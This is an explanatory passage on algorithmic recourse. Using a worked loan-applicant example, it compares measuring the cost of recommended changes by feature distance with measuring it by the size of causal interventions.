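# Measuring the cost of algorithmic recourse: feature distance or size of intervention

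## What is algorithmic recourse, and what does its cost function do?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing facts about themselves that the decision depends on. The term also covers advice on which facts to change. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan based on a statistical model's output, and the applicant wants to know what would get it approved next time. The same problem arises in hiring, insurance, medical treatment and the allocation of public services.

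The model is usually a classifier, a function h that takes a list of a person's features (salary, savings, age and so on) and returns either accept or refuse. The factual instance, x, is the person's features when the classifier refuses the person. A counterfactual instance, x′, is any set of feature values that the classifier would accept, and there are usually many. A recourse method searches these instances, or the actions that might lead to them, for the one with the lowest cost to the person. It compares them using a cost function, which assigns a number to every candidate change.

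Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model, and most later work has kept that condition. This is a simplification, because following the advice may change an applicant's actual chance of repaying a loan as well as the model's prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models recommended actions that change both the features and the true outcome, which is a case of performative prediction.

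### The two founding formulations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without disclosing how the model works inside. Their explanations are short conditional statements. An applicant on £30,000 a year learns, for example, that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement for a given person, they look for the accepted point that lies closest to the person's own. In its common form the problem reads:

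minimise dist(x, x′) over x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here dist measures how far apart two sets of feature values lie. Wachter and colleagues themselves folded the condition into the objective. For a model f that returns a score, and a target score y′, they solve:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

The first term penalises a candidate whose score misses the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the person. Raising λ step by step increases the penalty for a miss until the search finds a point whose score is close enough to y′. This point is the nearest counterfactual explanation.

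It can be useless to the person who receives it, because nothing in the problem prevents it from differing in age or race. Ustun and colleagues therefore wrote the problem in terms of actions. An action a is a list of amounts to add to the features, and the task becomes:

minimise cost(a; x) over a, subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The value +1 stands for approval, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x, which excludes changes such as becoming younger or losing a doctorate. The cost function need only assign zero cost to doing nothing and never assign a larger action a lower cost than a smaller one. Ustun and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, which accept a person when a weighted sum of features passes a threshold, and they used integer programming, a method of exact optimisation over discrete choices. The solver either returns the lowest-cost action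 or proves that no permitted action succeeds, in which case the person has no recourse under that model.

Both problems implicitly assume that features are independently manipulable, meaning that changing one feature leaves all the others unchanged. Under this assumption, a person who performs the action a arrives at x + a, and every feature outside a keeps its value.

### What the cost function decides

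Many different actions can reverse the same refusal. Ustun and colleagues call a list of these actions a flipset, and they give an example for a person whom a credit model turned down. The person could raise their most recent card payment from $0 to $790, or keep a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. Three combinations of payments, zero-balance months and low-spending months would also work. Each of the five options would reverse the refusal, so only the cost function can rank them.

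Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence on the distance function when they explained predicted law-school grades. Their neural network predicted a student's first-year grade from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT entrance exam, with 0 as the average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57. They used three distance functions to find the smallest change that would have raised this student's prediction to average. Plain squared distance, with race restricted to valid values, gave an LSAT score of 20.6 and an impossible grade-point average of 8.4. Rescaling each feature by its spread gave an LSAT score of 34.1 and a grade-point average of 2.9. A distance that favours changing few features gave an LSAT score of 34.9 and left the grade-point average unchanged.

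*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. Assuming for now that salary and balance move independently, the applicant could close the gap with a salary of $100,000, a balance of $30,000, or any mixture in between, such as $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more in the bank.

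Suppose the cost of a change is the rise in salary plus w times the rise in balance, where w is how much harder it is to save an extra dollar than to add a dollar to one's annual pay. Raising only the balance costs 5,000w and raising only the salary costs 25,000, so the recommendation switches at w = 5. A lender who sets w at 3 will tell the applicant to save $5,000. If the right value for this applicant is 8, following that advice costs 40,000, which is 60% more than the 25,000 a raise would have cost. The lender is right that the applicant will get the loan with $30,000 in the bank, and the advice is bad only because the cost function is wrong.

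Cost functions can also be used to compare models. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35. They measured the cost of recourse as the largest shift, in percentiles of the population, that the lowest-cost action requires in any single feature. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second, so the typical young person refused by the second model had to move some feature by at least 66 percentile points. A regulator could act on such a difference only if the percentile shift is a fair measure of what the change requires of people.

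### Structural causal models and interventions

People tend to save part of a raise. To describe this, recourse researchers use a few tools from causal inference, mostly from the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The noise term stands for everything that affects the feature and that the model leaves out. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, state the formal definition: a set of observed variables, a set of background variables, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the loan example, Karimi and colleagues assume that people save 30% of their salary, which gives two equations:

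salary := U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₂ stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or a year of high expenses. The sign := assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) explains in presenting the same framework. So a higher salary raises the balance, but paying money into the account does not change the salary. The classifier is separate from these equations and takes the values they produce as its inputs.

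Acting on a variable differs from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler that runs more often in some seasons than in others. Because of this, days when the sprinkler is running also differ from other days in rainfall. Switching it on by hand breaks that connection, because the season no longer affects whether it runs. Similarly, people with $30,000 in the bank earn more, on average, than people with $25,000, but depositing another $5,000 does not raise an applicant's income.

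Pearl's do-operator represents an action on a variable. The operation do(X = a) replaces the equation for X with X = a and leaves every other equation unchanged. This is a hard intervention, because the feature no longer depends on its usual causes. A soft intervention changes the equation but keeps at least some of its inputs. The soft interventions that matter most for recourse are additive, where the person adds an amount to a feature while its usual causes continue to affect it.

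Karimi and colleagues give examples of both soft and hard interventions. An applicant who borrows money from family and goes on saving 30% of their pay makes a soft intervention on their balance. A dose of insulin is also additive, because it cannot switch off the body's own regulation of insulin. An amputation is a hard intervention. The SCM doesn't determine which kind applies, so whoever builds the model has to decide, based on what the action actually does, before the search for the lowest-cost action starts.

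### A structural counterfactual by hand

Recourse concerns one particular person, so the model has to keep what is specific to that person. It does this with the structural counterfactual, which is the set of features the person would have after an intervention, with their noise terms held fixed. Pearl's procedure computes it in three steps, shown here for a $10,000 raise.

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from the factual instance. U₁ is 75,000. Saving 30% of $75,000 accounts for $22,500 of the balance, and the applicant has $25,000, so U₂ is 2,500.
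2. Action: replace the equation for salary with salary := 85,000, and keep the equation for the balance.
3. Prediction: work through the equations again with the same noise terms. The balance is now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The applicant ends up with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. The total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is exactly enough. The raise itself supplies 10,000 of the missing 25,000. The other 15,000 comes from the $3,000 that the raise adds to the balance, which the lender's formula multiplies by five. That $3,000 is a downstream effect, a change in one feature caused by an intervention on another. A cost based on feature distance counts both the raise and the change in balance, while an intervention cost counts only the raise.

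When the noise is added to the rest of the equation, as it is here, there is a shortcut for features the person has not acted on. The new value equals the old value, plus what the equation gives for the new values of its causes, minus what it gave for the old ones. The new balance is 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000.

Holding the noise fixed changes the answer. In the simulation that Karimi and colleagues built around this example, U₂ averages zero across the population. If an intervention set an average person's salary to $85,000, they would have a balance of $25,500, reach a total of 212,500 and still be refused. This applicant succeeds because their balance was already $2,500 above the amount given by the savings rule, and the three steps preserve that difference.

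The choice between hard and soft interventions matters just as much when the applicant does two things at once. Suppose they get the $10,000 raise and also receive $2,000 from family. If the gift is treated as additive, it is added to the new savings, so the balance is 25,000 + 3,000 + 2,000 = 30,000 and the total is 235,000. If it is treated as a hard intervention, the balance is set to its old value plus the gift, $27,000, which erases the savings from the raise. The total drops to 220,000 and the model predicts a refusal. The applicant would be refused the loan because of a $2,000 gift, an absurd result that arises only because the hard intervention treats the gift as if it stopped them from saving part of the raise.

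All of this arithmetic relies on the assumptions that the equations are right, that no hidden factor drives both salary and balance, and that the noise terms can be worked out from the observed features. It also assumes that the noise terms stay fixed, which Plečko and colleagues dispute because people reapply later, when their circumstances have partly changed. A student who retakes an exam after two weeks has the same ability, but may have slept less and be more stressed. Plečko and colleagues therefore treat the old and new noise terms as related but not identical, and the standard calculation as the special case in which nothing has changed.

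### Why, which state, and what to do

A refused loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused, what sort of applicant it would have accepted, or what to do now. Researchers have often treated an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

The reasons for a refusal depend on how the classifier weighs the applicant's features. In the United States, a lender must send a refused applicant a notice giving "the principal reason for the denial", and Ustun and colleagues propose attaching a flipset to it. They state that the actions in a flipset do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction. In the loan example, advice to save another $5,000 does not show that a low balance caused the refusal, because the balance already contributes 125,000 of the applicant's total of 200,000.

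A nearest counterfactual explanation shows the applicant which state the lender would accept. Wachter and colleagues define it as a claim about the score the model would have returned if certain variables had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Whether the claim is true depends only on the classifier, not on how the variables affect one another in the world. They admit that their method naively treats the variables as independent, but defend this for people checking their records for errors, since a mistake in one entry need not accompany a mistake in another. That defence applies to two of their stated aims, helping people to understand a decision and to contest it. Their third aim is to help people obtain a different decision in future, and they warn that unforeseen dependencies, such as a change of career that also raises income, may undermine advice given for this purpose.

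In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) treat the question of why a person was rejected as a question about which states, or sets of feature values, the classifier would have accepted. They do so because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. They treat the question of what action the person should take separately, because answering it requires knowing how the features affect one another as well as how the classifier works. The vast majority of the more than fifty technical papers they reviewed produced accepted states, not recommended actions.

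Beretta illustrates the gap with a student who answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails. The student would have passed with answer A on question 3 and answer B on question 6. This is true but doesn't help the student prepare for next week's resit, for which the useful advice is to study derivatives and integrals. Beretta also describes a mountaineer looking for shelter before dark. The nearest refuge in a straight line may not be the quickest to reach on foot, and the mountaineer can only work out which to head for with a map of the terrain.

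Someone who treats an accepted state as an instruction may make a change that doesn't help, or a larger change than they need. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe a farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill because a higher elevation would improve the predicted yield. Higher ground is also colder, so the prediction may not improve. In the loan example, the lender would accept a salary of $100,000 with a balance of $25,000. But when an applicant's salary rises to $100,000, their balance also grows, to $32,500, which brings their total to 262,500, far above the threshold. The applicant got a raise of $25,000, but $10,000 would have been enough.

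## How is cost measured as feature distance, and what does that assume?

A feature distance measures how far the counterfactual instance lies from the factual instance, regardless of what caused the difference. For the loan applicant, the nearest accepted points that differ in only one feature have either a salary $25,000 (33%) higher or a bank balance $5,000 (20%) higher. The distance formula determines which of these is nearer, and whether a point that combines smaller changes to both is nearer than either.

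### Counting changes and adding them up

Write δₖ for the change in feature k, and sₖ for a scale that makes features in different units comparable. The most common distances are:

- L0: the number of features with δₖ ≠ 0
- L1: Σ |δₖ| / sₖ
- L2: √( Σ (δₖ / sₖ)² )
- L∞: the largest value of |δₖ| / sₖ

If a dollar of salary and a dollar of savings count equally, these give the loan applicant different answers.

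| Distance | Nearest accepted point | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Enough extra salary alone, or enough extra balance alone | 1 |
| L1 | $5,000 more balance | 5,000 |
| L2 | $962 more salary and $4,808 more balance | 4,903 |
| L∞ | $4,167 more of each | 4,167 |

Each dollar in the bank counts for five in the lender's formula, so L1, the sum of the changes, is smallest when the whole change goes into the balance. L2 squares each change, so the first few dollars in any feature add very little to the distance, and the nearest point changes both salary and balance. L∞ depends only on the largest change. L0 counts the features that change and ignores the size of the changes, so a salary of $1 million is as near as one of $100,000. Researchers therefore tend to combine L0 with other distances. *GeCo* (2021), which describes a fast search for counterfactual explanations, uses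 a weighted sum of L0, L1 and L∞, and the survey by Karimi and colleagues gives a version that also includes L2.

Dollars are a poor common unit even here, because a salary arrives every year and a balance does not. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people typically lie from the middle value:

dist(x, x′) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

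MADₖ = median of |Xₖ − median(Xₖ)| across the people in the data

This distance gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely. It uses medians because a few extreme values barely affect them, and the L1 norm because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes an explanation easier to communicate.

For the loan applicant, this choice sets w, the difficulty of saving an extra dollar relative to earning one, to the MAD of salary divided by the MAD of balance. If the MADs are $20,000 and $5,000, w is 4 and the advice is to save. If the MAD of balance is $3,000 instead, w is about 6.7 and the advice is to get a raise. But a feature can vary widely for reasons unrelated to how easy it is to change. Savings, for example, may differ because some people inherited money. The formula also fails when more than half of people have the same value for a feature, such as the number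 of past defaults, because the MAD is then zero.

### Mixed data and percentiles

Some features are categories, such as the type of employment contract, and a change of category has no obvious size. Gower's distance handles categories and numbers together. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) writes it as an average over all d features:

dist(x, x′) = (1/d) × ( Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / (maxᵢ − minᵢ) + number of categories that change )

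The sum covers the numerical features, and the result lies between 0 and 1. A change of category always counts as much as a move across the full range of a numerical feature. If salaries run from $0 to $250,000, moving from a temporary to a permanent contract counts as much as a $250,000 raise, and ten times as much as the $25,000 raise. The range is also sensitive to outliers. If one customer has $10 million in the bank, the measured cost of saving more would be close to zero for everyone else, unless someone sets the range by hand.

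None of these distances depends on a person's starting point. Beretta describes two loan applicants who both need a raise of $700 a month. One earns $8,000 a month and the other $1,200, so the raise is about 9% of the first salary and 58% of the second, but the distance is the same.

The percentile measures that Ustun and colleagues propose do depend on the starting point. Let Qₖ(v) be the share of the population whose value of feature k is v or less. The maximum percentile shift, which they use to audit models, is:

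cost(a; x) = the largest value of |Qₖ(xₖ + aₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

If most people earn close to $1,200 a month, an extra $700 takes the lower earner past far more people than the higher earner, so it costs more. However, the measure gives 0.05 both for a move from the 50th to the 55th percentile and for a move from the 90th to the 95th, and the second is probably harder. For flipsets, which should list easy changes, Ustun and colleagues use the total log-percentile shift instead. With the fraction arranged so that increases have a positive cost, it is:

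cost(a; x) = Σ log( (1 − Qₖ(xₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(xₖ + aₖ)) )

The fraction divides the share of people above the person before the change by the share above them afterward. A move from the 50th to the 55th percentile gives 0.50/0.45, and the natural log of that is a cost of 0.11. A move from the 90th to the 95th gives 0.10/0.05 and a cost of 0.69, more than six times as much. By default, both measures assume that moving one percentile is equally hard in every feature, though a domain expert can supply other weights.

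### Distances that follow the shape of the data

Salary and savings tend to rise together, and the formulas above ignore this. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of it through the covariance matrix C, which records how each feature varies and how each pair varies together:

dist(x, x′) = √( (x′ − x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x′ − x) )

Suppose the correlation between salary and balance is 0.8. Raising the salary alone by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.67. Raising both features by one standard deviation gives only 1.05, because the combined change follows the trend in the population. Raising the salary and lowering the balance, each by one standard deviation, gives 3.16.

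In *DACE*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods recommend unrealistic actions because they neglect correlations and outliers. Their cost function combines the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which is high for points in sparser regions than their neighbours. In linear causal models, the Mahalanobis distance has an exact link to the size of an intervention, but covariance doesn't show which feature affects the other. Raising the balance alone by one standard deviation also gives a distance of 1.67, although a pay rise adds to this applicant's savings and a deposit adds nothing to their salary.

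Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, consider the route to the counterfactual instance as well as its location. They give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are advised to double their salary, which may be hard to do without first gaining skills. Their cost is the length of a path γ from x to x′, where each stretch counts for more if few people in the data resemble that stretch:

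length(γ) = ∫ f(p(γ(t))) · |γ′(t)| dt

Here p is the density of the data, and f falls as density rises. In the experiments f(p) is −log p, so a step through a region of density 0.01 counts as 6.6 times as long as the same step through a region of density 0.5.

Poyiadzi and colleagues find the shortest path by turning the data into a network. They link people whose features are close, remove links that would require an impossible change, such as a change of sex, and weight each remaining link by its length and the density of the data at its midpoint. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then searches for the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to someone whom the model accepts with enough confidence. It may choose a farther accepted person over a nearer one if every path to the nearer one runs through regions with little data.

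A dense path shows that there are people at every stage along it, but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave open how closely their suggestions match the changes people really make.

Requiring realistic profiles can increase the plain distance but never reduce it, because it rules out some accepted points. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) prove in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* that the distance at most doubles if the search uses a perfect generative model of the data, though they expect a larger gap in practice. But in their experiments, recommendations that stayed close to real data were more likely to hold under a different model of similar accuracy, which matters to an applicant whose lender updates its model before they reapply.

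### The two assumptions

Karimi and colleagues identify two assumptions that people make when they turn a nearest counterfactual instance into advice:

- The difference between the factual and the counterfactual instance is itself the action. A person who makes those changes arrives at the counterfactual instance.
- Distance and cost correspond one to one, so a larger action means a larger distance and a higher cost.

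In the loan example, the feature difference matches the required action for only one of the two recommendations. The balance affects no other feature, so an applicant who deposits $5,000 arrives at exactly a $75,000 salary and a $30,000 balance. A $25,000 raise, however, also increases the balance. The applicant could reach a salary of $100,000 with the old balance only by getting rid of the extra savings, which would take some effort and weaken their application. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person arrives at the nearest counterfactual instance only if the features they act on have no effect on other features. Restricting advice to such features would guarantee this, but the lender could then never suggest a second job, because the extra income would also raise the balance.

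Ustun and colleagues noticed a practical form of this problem. Someone who follows a flipset may still fail if they unknowingly change a feature that the flipset leaves out. They suggest adding a list of features that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change as a buffer. Even with such a list, the cost function would leave out the effort of keeping those features unchanged.

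Distance can also misstate cost when features depend on each other. The $10,000 raise that is enough for approval has an L1 distance of 13,000 in dollars, because the distance also counts the resulting savings. Distance understates the cost if the applicant gets a $25,000 raise and forces the balance to stay at $25,000, because the effort of doing so adds nothing to the distance. In a medical example from the survey by Karimi and colleagues, a person who takes too much headache medicine has done more than someone who took the correct dose, but may not recover, in which case their symptoms have changed less.

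None of this can happen when features can be changed independently. Every difference between the two instances is then a change the person made, and every feature they leave alone keeps its value without any effort. The difference and the action are the same list of numbers, so a formula for the size of one also gives the size of the other. Both assumptions therefore amount to assuming this independence.

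Even then, someone has to choose a formula that reflects effort. Most distances are symmetric, so they treat saving $500 and spending $500 as equal effort, but Karimi and colleagues point out that spending is easier. Beretta notes that percentile shifts are also symmetric.

### The case for feature distance

The main advantage of measuring cost as a distance is that it requires no causal model. Karimi and colleagues stress in their survey that observational data alone cannot determine the causal relationships among features. Wachter and colleagues use the example of a neural network that predicts diabetes risk from eight variables. They argue that building an accurate causal model of variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and explaining it to the public, is "extremely challenging and may be irrelevant".

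From one of their explanations, a woman learns that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. She cannot simply set her insulin to that level, but she now knows which measurement would have changed the score and how different it would have had to be.

Most distances also take little computation. Ustun and colleagues' solver needs less than a tenth of a second per person. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser that can train the classifier seems to work for their search. The density-based path is an exception. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of people in the data. For 100,000 people, the table would have ten billion entries, so the paper used only a sample of its data.

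Feature distance is best justified when the question is about the classifier. An auditor can set each of a model's inputs separately, so the inputs are independently manipulable even if the features affect one another in the real world. If the nearest counterfactual instance for a law student has a different race, then the model's prediction for that student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only some of the ways the prediction could change.

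*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses Gower's distance to test whether language models suggest larger changes than necessary when they give counterfactual explanations for their own predictions. No one has to carry out these changes, so it doesn't matter what would cause them.

Audits can also reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ustun and colleagues trained several credit models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. Test error barely changed, but the median cost of recourse, measured in percentile shift, rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse. Whether people have recourse depends on the model and the permitted actions, but the near doubling of cost reflects their effort only as well as percentile shift measures it.

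### Distance in current research

Feature distance is still a standard measure of cost. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, reports the L2 distance as the overall cost of the recommended changes, along with the number of features changed. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the same two measures and describes them as widely used. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses Gower's distance to search for recourse, and *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) checks that its results hold under weighted L1, weighted L2 and a mixture of both.

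The "intervention cost" defined in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) is a feature distance, despite its name. It combines closeness to the factual instance with the number of features changed.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, show how far a distance can go with better weights. They simulate applicants who compete for a limited number of places, receive advice when they fail, and may reapply later. The system that gives the advice learns by trial and error, using the cost:

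cost = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the system's current estimate of how hard feature i is to change. The estimates improve with experience, so the advice shifts towards features that applicants can change more easily. Ceccon and colleagues compared this system with a version that set the same kind of target scores but used Ustun and colleagues' method to choose the changes. Their system achieved a better balance between advice that applicants managed to carry out and advice that got them accepted.

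Some features in the simulation are harder to change than others, which inherently favors a method that learns these difficulties over one that ignores them. The simulation also draws each feature independently, with no causal links between them. The differences between an applicant's original and final features are therefore exactly the changes the applicant makes, and a weighted distance is a reasonable measure of their cost. Ceccon and colleagues describe their setting as non-causal and leave applicants whose features affect one another to future work.

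## How is cost measured when an action is an intervention?

An intervention cost, as in Beretta's formulation, covers the changes a person makes directly but not the effects of those changes. For someone who moves to a better-paid job, the cost includes finding the job but not the resulting increase in salary.

### The minimal-intervention problem

Karimi and colleagues turned this rule into an optimisation problem, which they call recourse through minimal interventions:

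minimise cost(A; x) over A, subject to h(xᴬ) ≠ h(x), A ∈ F and xᴬ ∈ P

A is a set of interventions, which lists the features the person acts on and the size of each change. xᴬ is the structural counterfactual, the features this person would have after A. F contains the actions the person can perform, and P contains the realistic sets of features. The new features appear only in the constraints, which require that the classifier accept them and that they be plausible. Their distance from the old features is not part of the cost.

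A search program has to compute xᴬ for every A it tries. Karimi and colleagues show how to do this for additive-noise models, where each feature is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term: xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ) + uᵢ. Here paᵢ stands for the values of feature i's direct causes. Abduction, action and prediction then reduce to one line per feature. If the person makes a hard intervention that changes feature i by δᵢ, the new value is:

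xᴬᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ

If they do not act on feature i, it is:

xᴬᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(paᴬᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ)

For soft interventions, a single line covers both cases, with δᵢ = 0 for features the person leaves alone:

xᴬᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ(paᴬᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ)

The program works from causes to effects, because each line depends on the new values of the feature's causes. Existing search methods can use these formulas as a constraint, and Karimi and colleagues extended a program that finds nearest counterfactual explanations. But the search is larger because it also includes choosing which features to act on. With 20 actionable features, there are more than a million combinations.

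For the cost, they add up the changes to the features in A, each divided by that feature's range Rᵢ:

cost(A; x) = Σ |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, over the features the person acts on

An L1 distance scaled by range has the same terms, but it sums over every feature that ends up different. Later work has kept the intervention-based approach. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses the same problem and the same range-scaled cost to measure the effort an individual needs to reach a given outcome. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) also defines a recommendation as a minimal or nearly minimal set of interventions.

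### Solving the loan example

Each dollar of a raise also increases savings by $0.30, so it adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the lender's total. The smallest raise that closes the gap of 25,000 is therefore $10,000. The smallest sufficient deposit is still $5,000.

Let w again be the difficulty of saving an extra dollar relative to earning one. Under the range-scaled cost, w is the range of salary divided by the range of balance. The raise costs 10,000 and the deposit costs 5,000w, so the recommendation switches from saving to a raise at w = 2. When salary and balance move independently, it switches at w = 5. If w is between 2 and 5, a lender will recommend saving under an L1 distance and a raise under an intervention cost. Karimi and colleagues simulated this example and found that the deposit cost about twice as much as the raise, which implies a w of about 4.

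The $10,000 raise leaves no margin, since $9,999 would not be enough. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, 2021) prove that this is typical of minimum-cost actions. They assume that larger changes take more effort, that people can always make a smaller version of a feasible change, and that noise is additive. Under these conditions, someone almost identical to the applicant could take the same action and still fail. The theorem also covers methods that ignore causal links, so it applies to recommendations under either measure.

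### Reaching the intended point

Suppose a lender gives an applicant the nearest counterfactual instance, and the applicant changes exactly the features that differ. Karimi and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that, in general, the applicant arrives at that instance if and only if the changed features have no descendants, meaning features they affect directly or through others.

The proof follows from the formulas for xᴬ. If no other feature depends on the changed ones, the causes of every other feature stay the same, so the term fᵢ(paᴬᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ) is zero and those features keep their values. If another feature does depend on a changed one, this term is usually not zero and that feature changes too. The words "in general" allow for exceptions, such as a feature that changes in steps and may not respond to a small change in its cause.

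The proof counts only descendants outside the set of changed features. An applicant who aims to raise both salary and bank balance by $4,167 can hit that target exactly by setting both with hard interventions, even though salary affects balance. If they instead get the raise and deposit $4,167 on top of their usual saving, their balance ends up $1,250 above the target.

An applicant who misses the target in this way still gets the loan, but others may not. Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that approves a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. A person with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, they need 0.5 / (1 − α) more. With α = 0.5, raising income by 0.5 also raises spending by 0.25, so the gap is only 0.75 and the lender refuses again. The person needs 1 more unit of income. If α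 is 1 or more, no increase is enough.

### Why the minimal intervention never costs more

Proposition 4.1 compares the minimal intervention with the action a person would derive from the nearest counterfactual instance, measuring both by the intervention cost. If the derived action is feasible and succeeds, the minimal intervention costs no more, because it is by definition the lowest-cost feasible action that succeeds. This would be true of any cost function, even one that reflected effort badly. The proposition does not give the size of the difference, which may be zero.

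Conversely, the nearest counterfactual instance is by definition no farther away than the point the minimal intervention leads to. With w = 4, the $5,000 deposit moves the applicant a distance of 20,000 and has an intervention cost of 20,000. The $10,000 raise moves them 10,000 + 4 × 3,000 = 22,000 and has an intervention cost of 10,000. The deposit is better by distance and the raise by intervention cost, so neither inequality is evidence about which measure reflects effort.

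In the proposition, "succeeds" also has to mean that the action works after its downstream effects, although Karimi and colleagues express it as the classifier accepting the nearest counterfactual instance. In the example from Plečko and colleagues, the lender would accept an income of 1.5 with spending of 0.5. Raising income by 0.5 costs half as much as the full unit the person needs, but after its downstream effects the person doesn't reach that combination.

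### From which value should a change count?

A feature distance leaves out the effort of holding a feature at its current value. Karimi and colleagues' formula does too, because it measures each δᵢ from the current value, so a feature held there has δᵢ = 0.

If an applicant gets a $25,000 raise and holds their balance at $25,000, the balance is one of the features they act on. But its δ is zero, so undoing $7,500 of saving adds nothing to the cost.

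Karimi and colleagues give another example but don't discuss its cost. The farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill could build a climate-controlled greenhouse to cancel the drop in temperature. If the greenhouse keeps the rice at exactly the old temperature, the greenhouse has zero cost under the formula.

The remedy is to measure each change from the value the feature would have had if the person had not acted on it:

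aᵢ = (xᴬᵢ − xᵢ) − (fᵢ(paᴬᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ))

The first bracket is the total change in the feature, and the second is the part that its causes produce. The difference is the person's own contribution, which equals the amount a soft intervention would have to add to reach the same value. The table shows the results for the loan applicant with w = 4, assuming that spending a dollar takes as much effort as saving one.

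| Action | Cost measured from present values | Cost measured from the values the causes would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit $5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Raise salary by $10,000 and leave the balance alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Raise salary by $10,000 and set the balance to $28,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| Raise salary by $25,000 and hold the balance at $25,000 | 25,000 | 55,000 |

The second and third rows describe the same events. Their costs differ in the middle column only because one description lists the balance as a feature the applicant acts on. This difference does little harm, since a search for the lowest cost will pick the description with the lower cost. The problem in the last row is more serious. 55,000 is probably too high, because spending money is easier than saving it, but 25,000 doesn't count the undone saving at all.

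This applicant has no reason to hold their balance down. But when a downstream effect hurts the person, as in the income and spending example, a search will hold the affected feature still if doing so adds no cost. Suppose the person can also cut their spending directly, and that cutting a unit takes three times as much effort as earning one. If cost is measured from present values, the lowest-cost plan is to earn 0.5 more and hold spending still, at a cost of 0.5. But holding spending still means cutting the 0.25 that the extra income would have added, so the true cost is 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25. Earning a full unit more and letting spending rise costs 1. That is still twice the distance to the nearest accepted point, so an intervention cost can exceed a feature distance when the effort of holding a feature still is counted.

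*Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar correction, called the actual perturbation. In its synthetic credit data, working an extra hour a day raises income by 4 points and lowers health by half a point. In the example, a person has to work one more hour a day, raise their income by 4 points and raise their health by 3 points. If they increase their hours first, this produces the full income gain at no added cost, but they then have to raise their health by 3.5 points because the longer hours lowered it by half a point.

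The correction is only partial. Kanamori and colleagues assume that later changes don't affect a feature the person has already changed. So someone who improves their health first needs only 3 points, and the cost leaves out the half point that longer hours would take away. Their ordering cost also leaves out features whose total change is zero, such as a balance held at exactly $25,000. They add this ordering cost to an ordinary feature distance, so the income gained without a separate action still counts towards the total.

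### In a linear model, intervention cost is a distance

When every effect is proportional to its cause, the corrected cost has a simple form. Write the causal model as:

x = Bx + u

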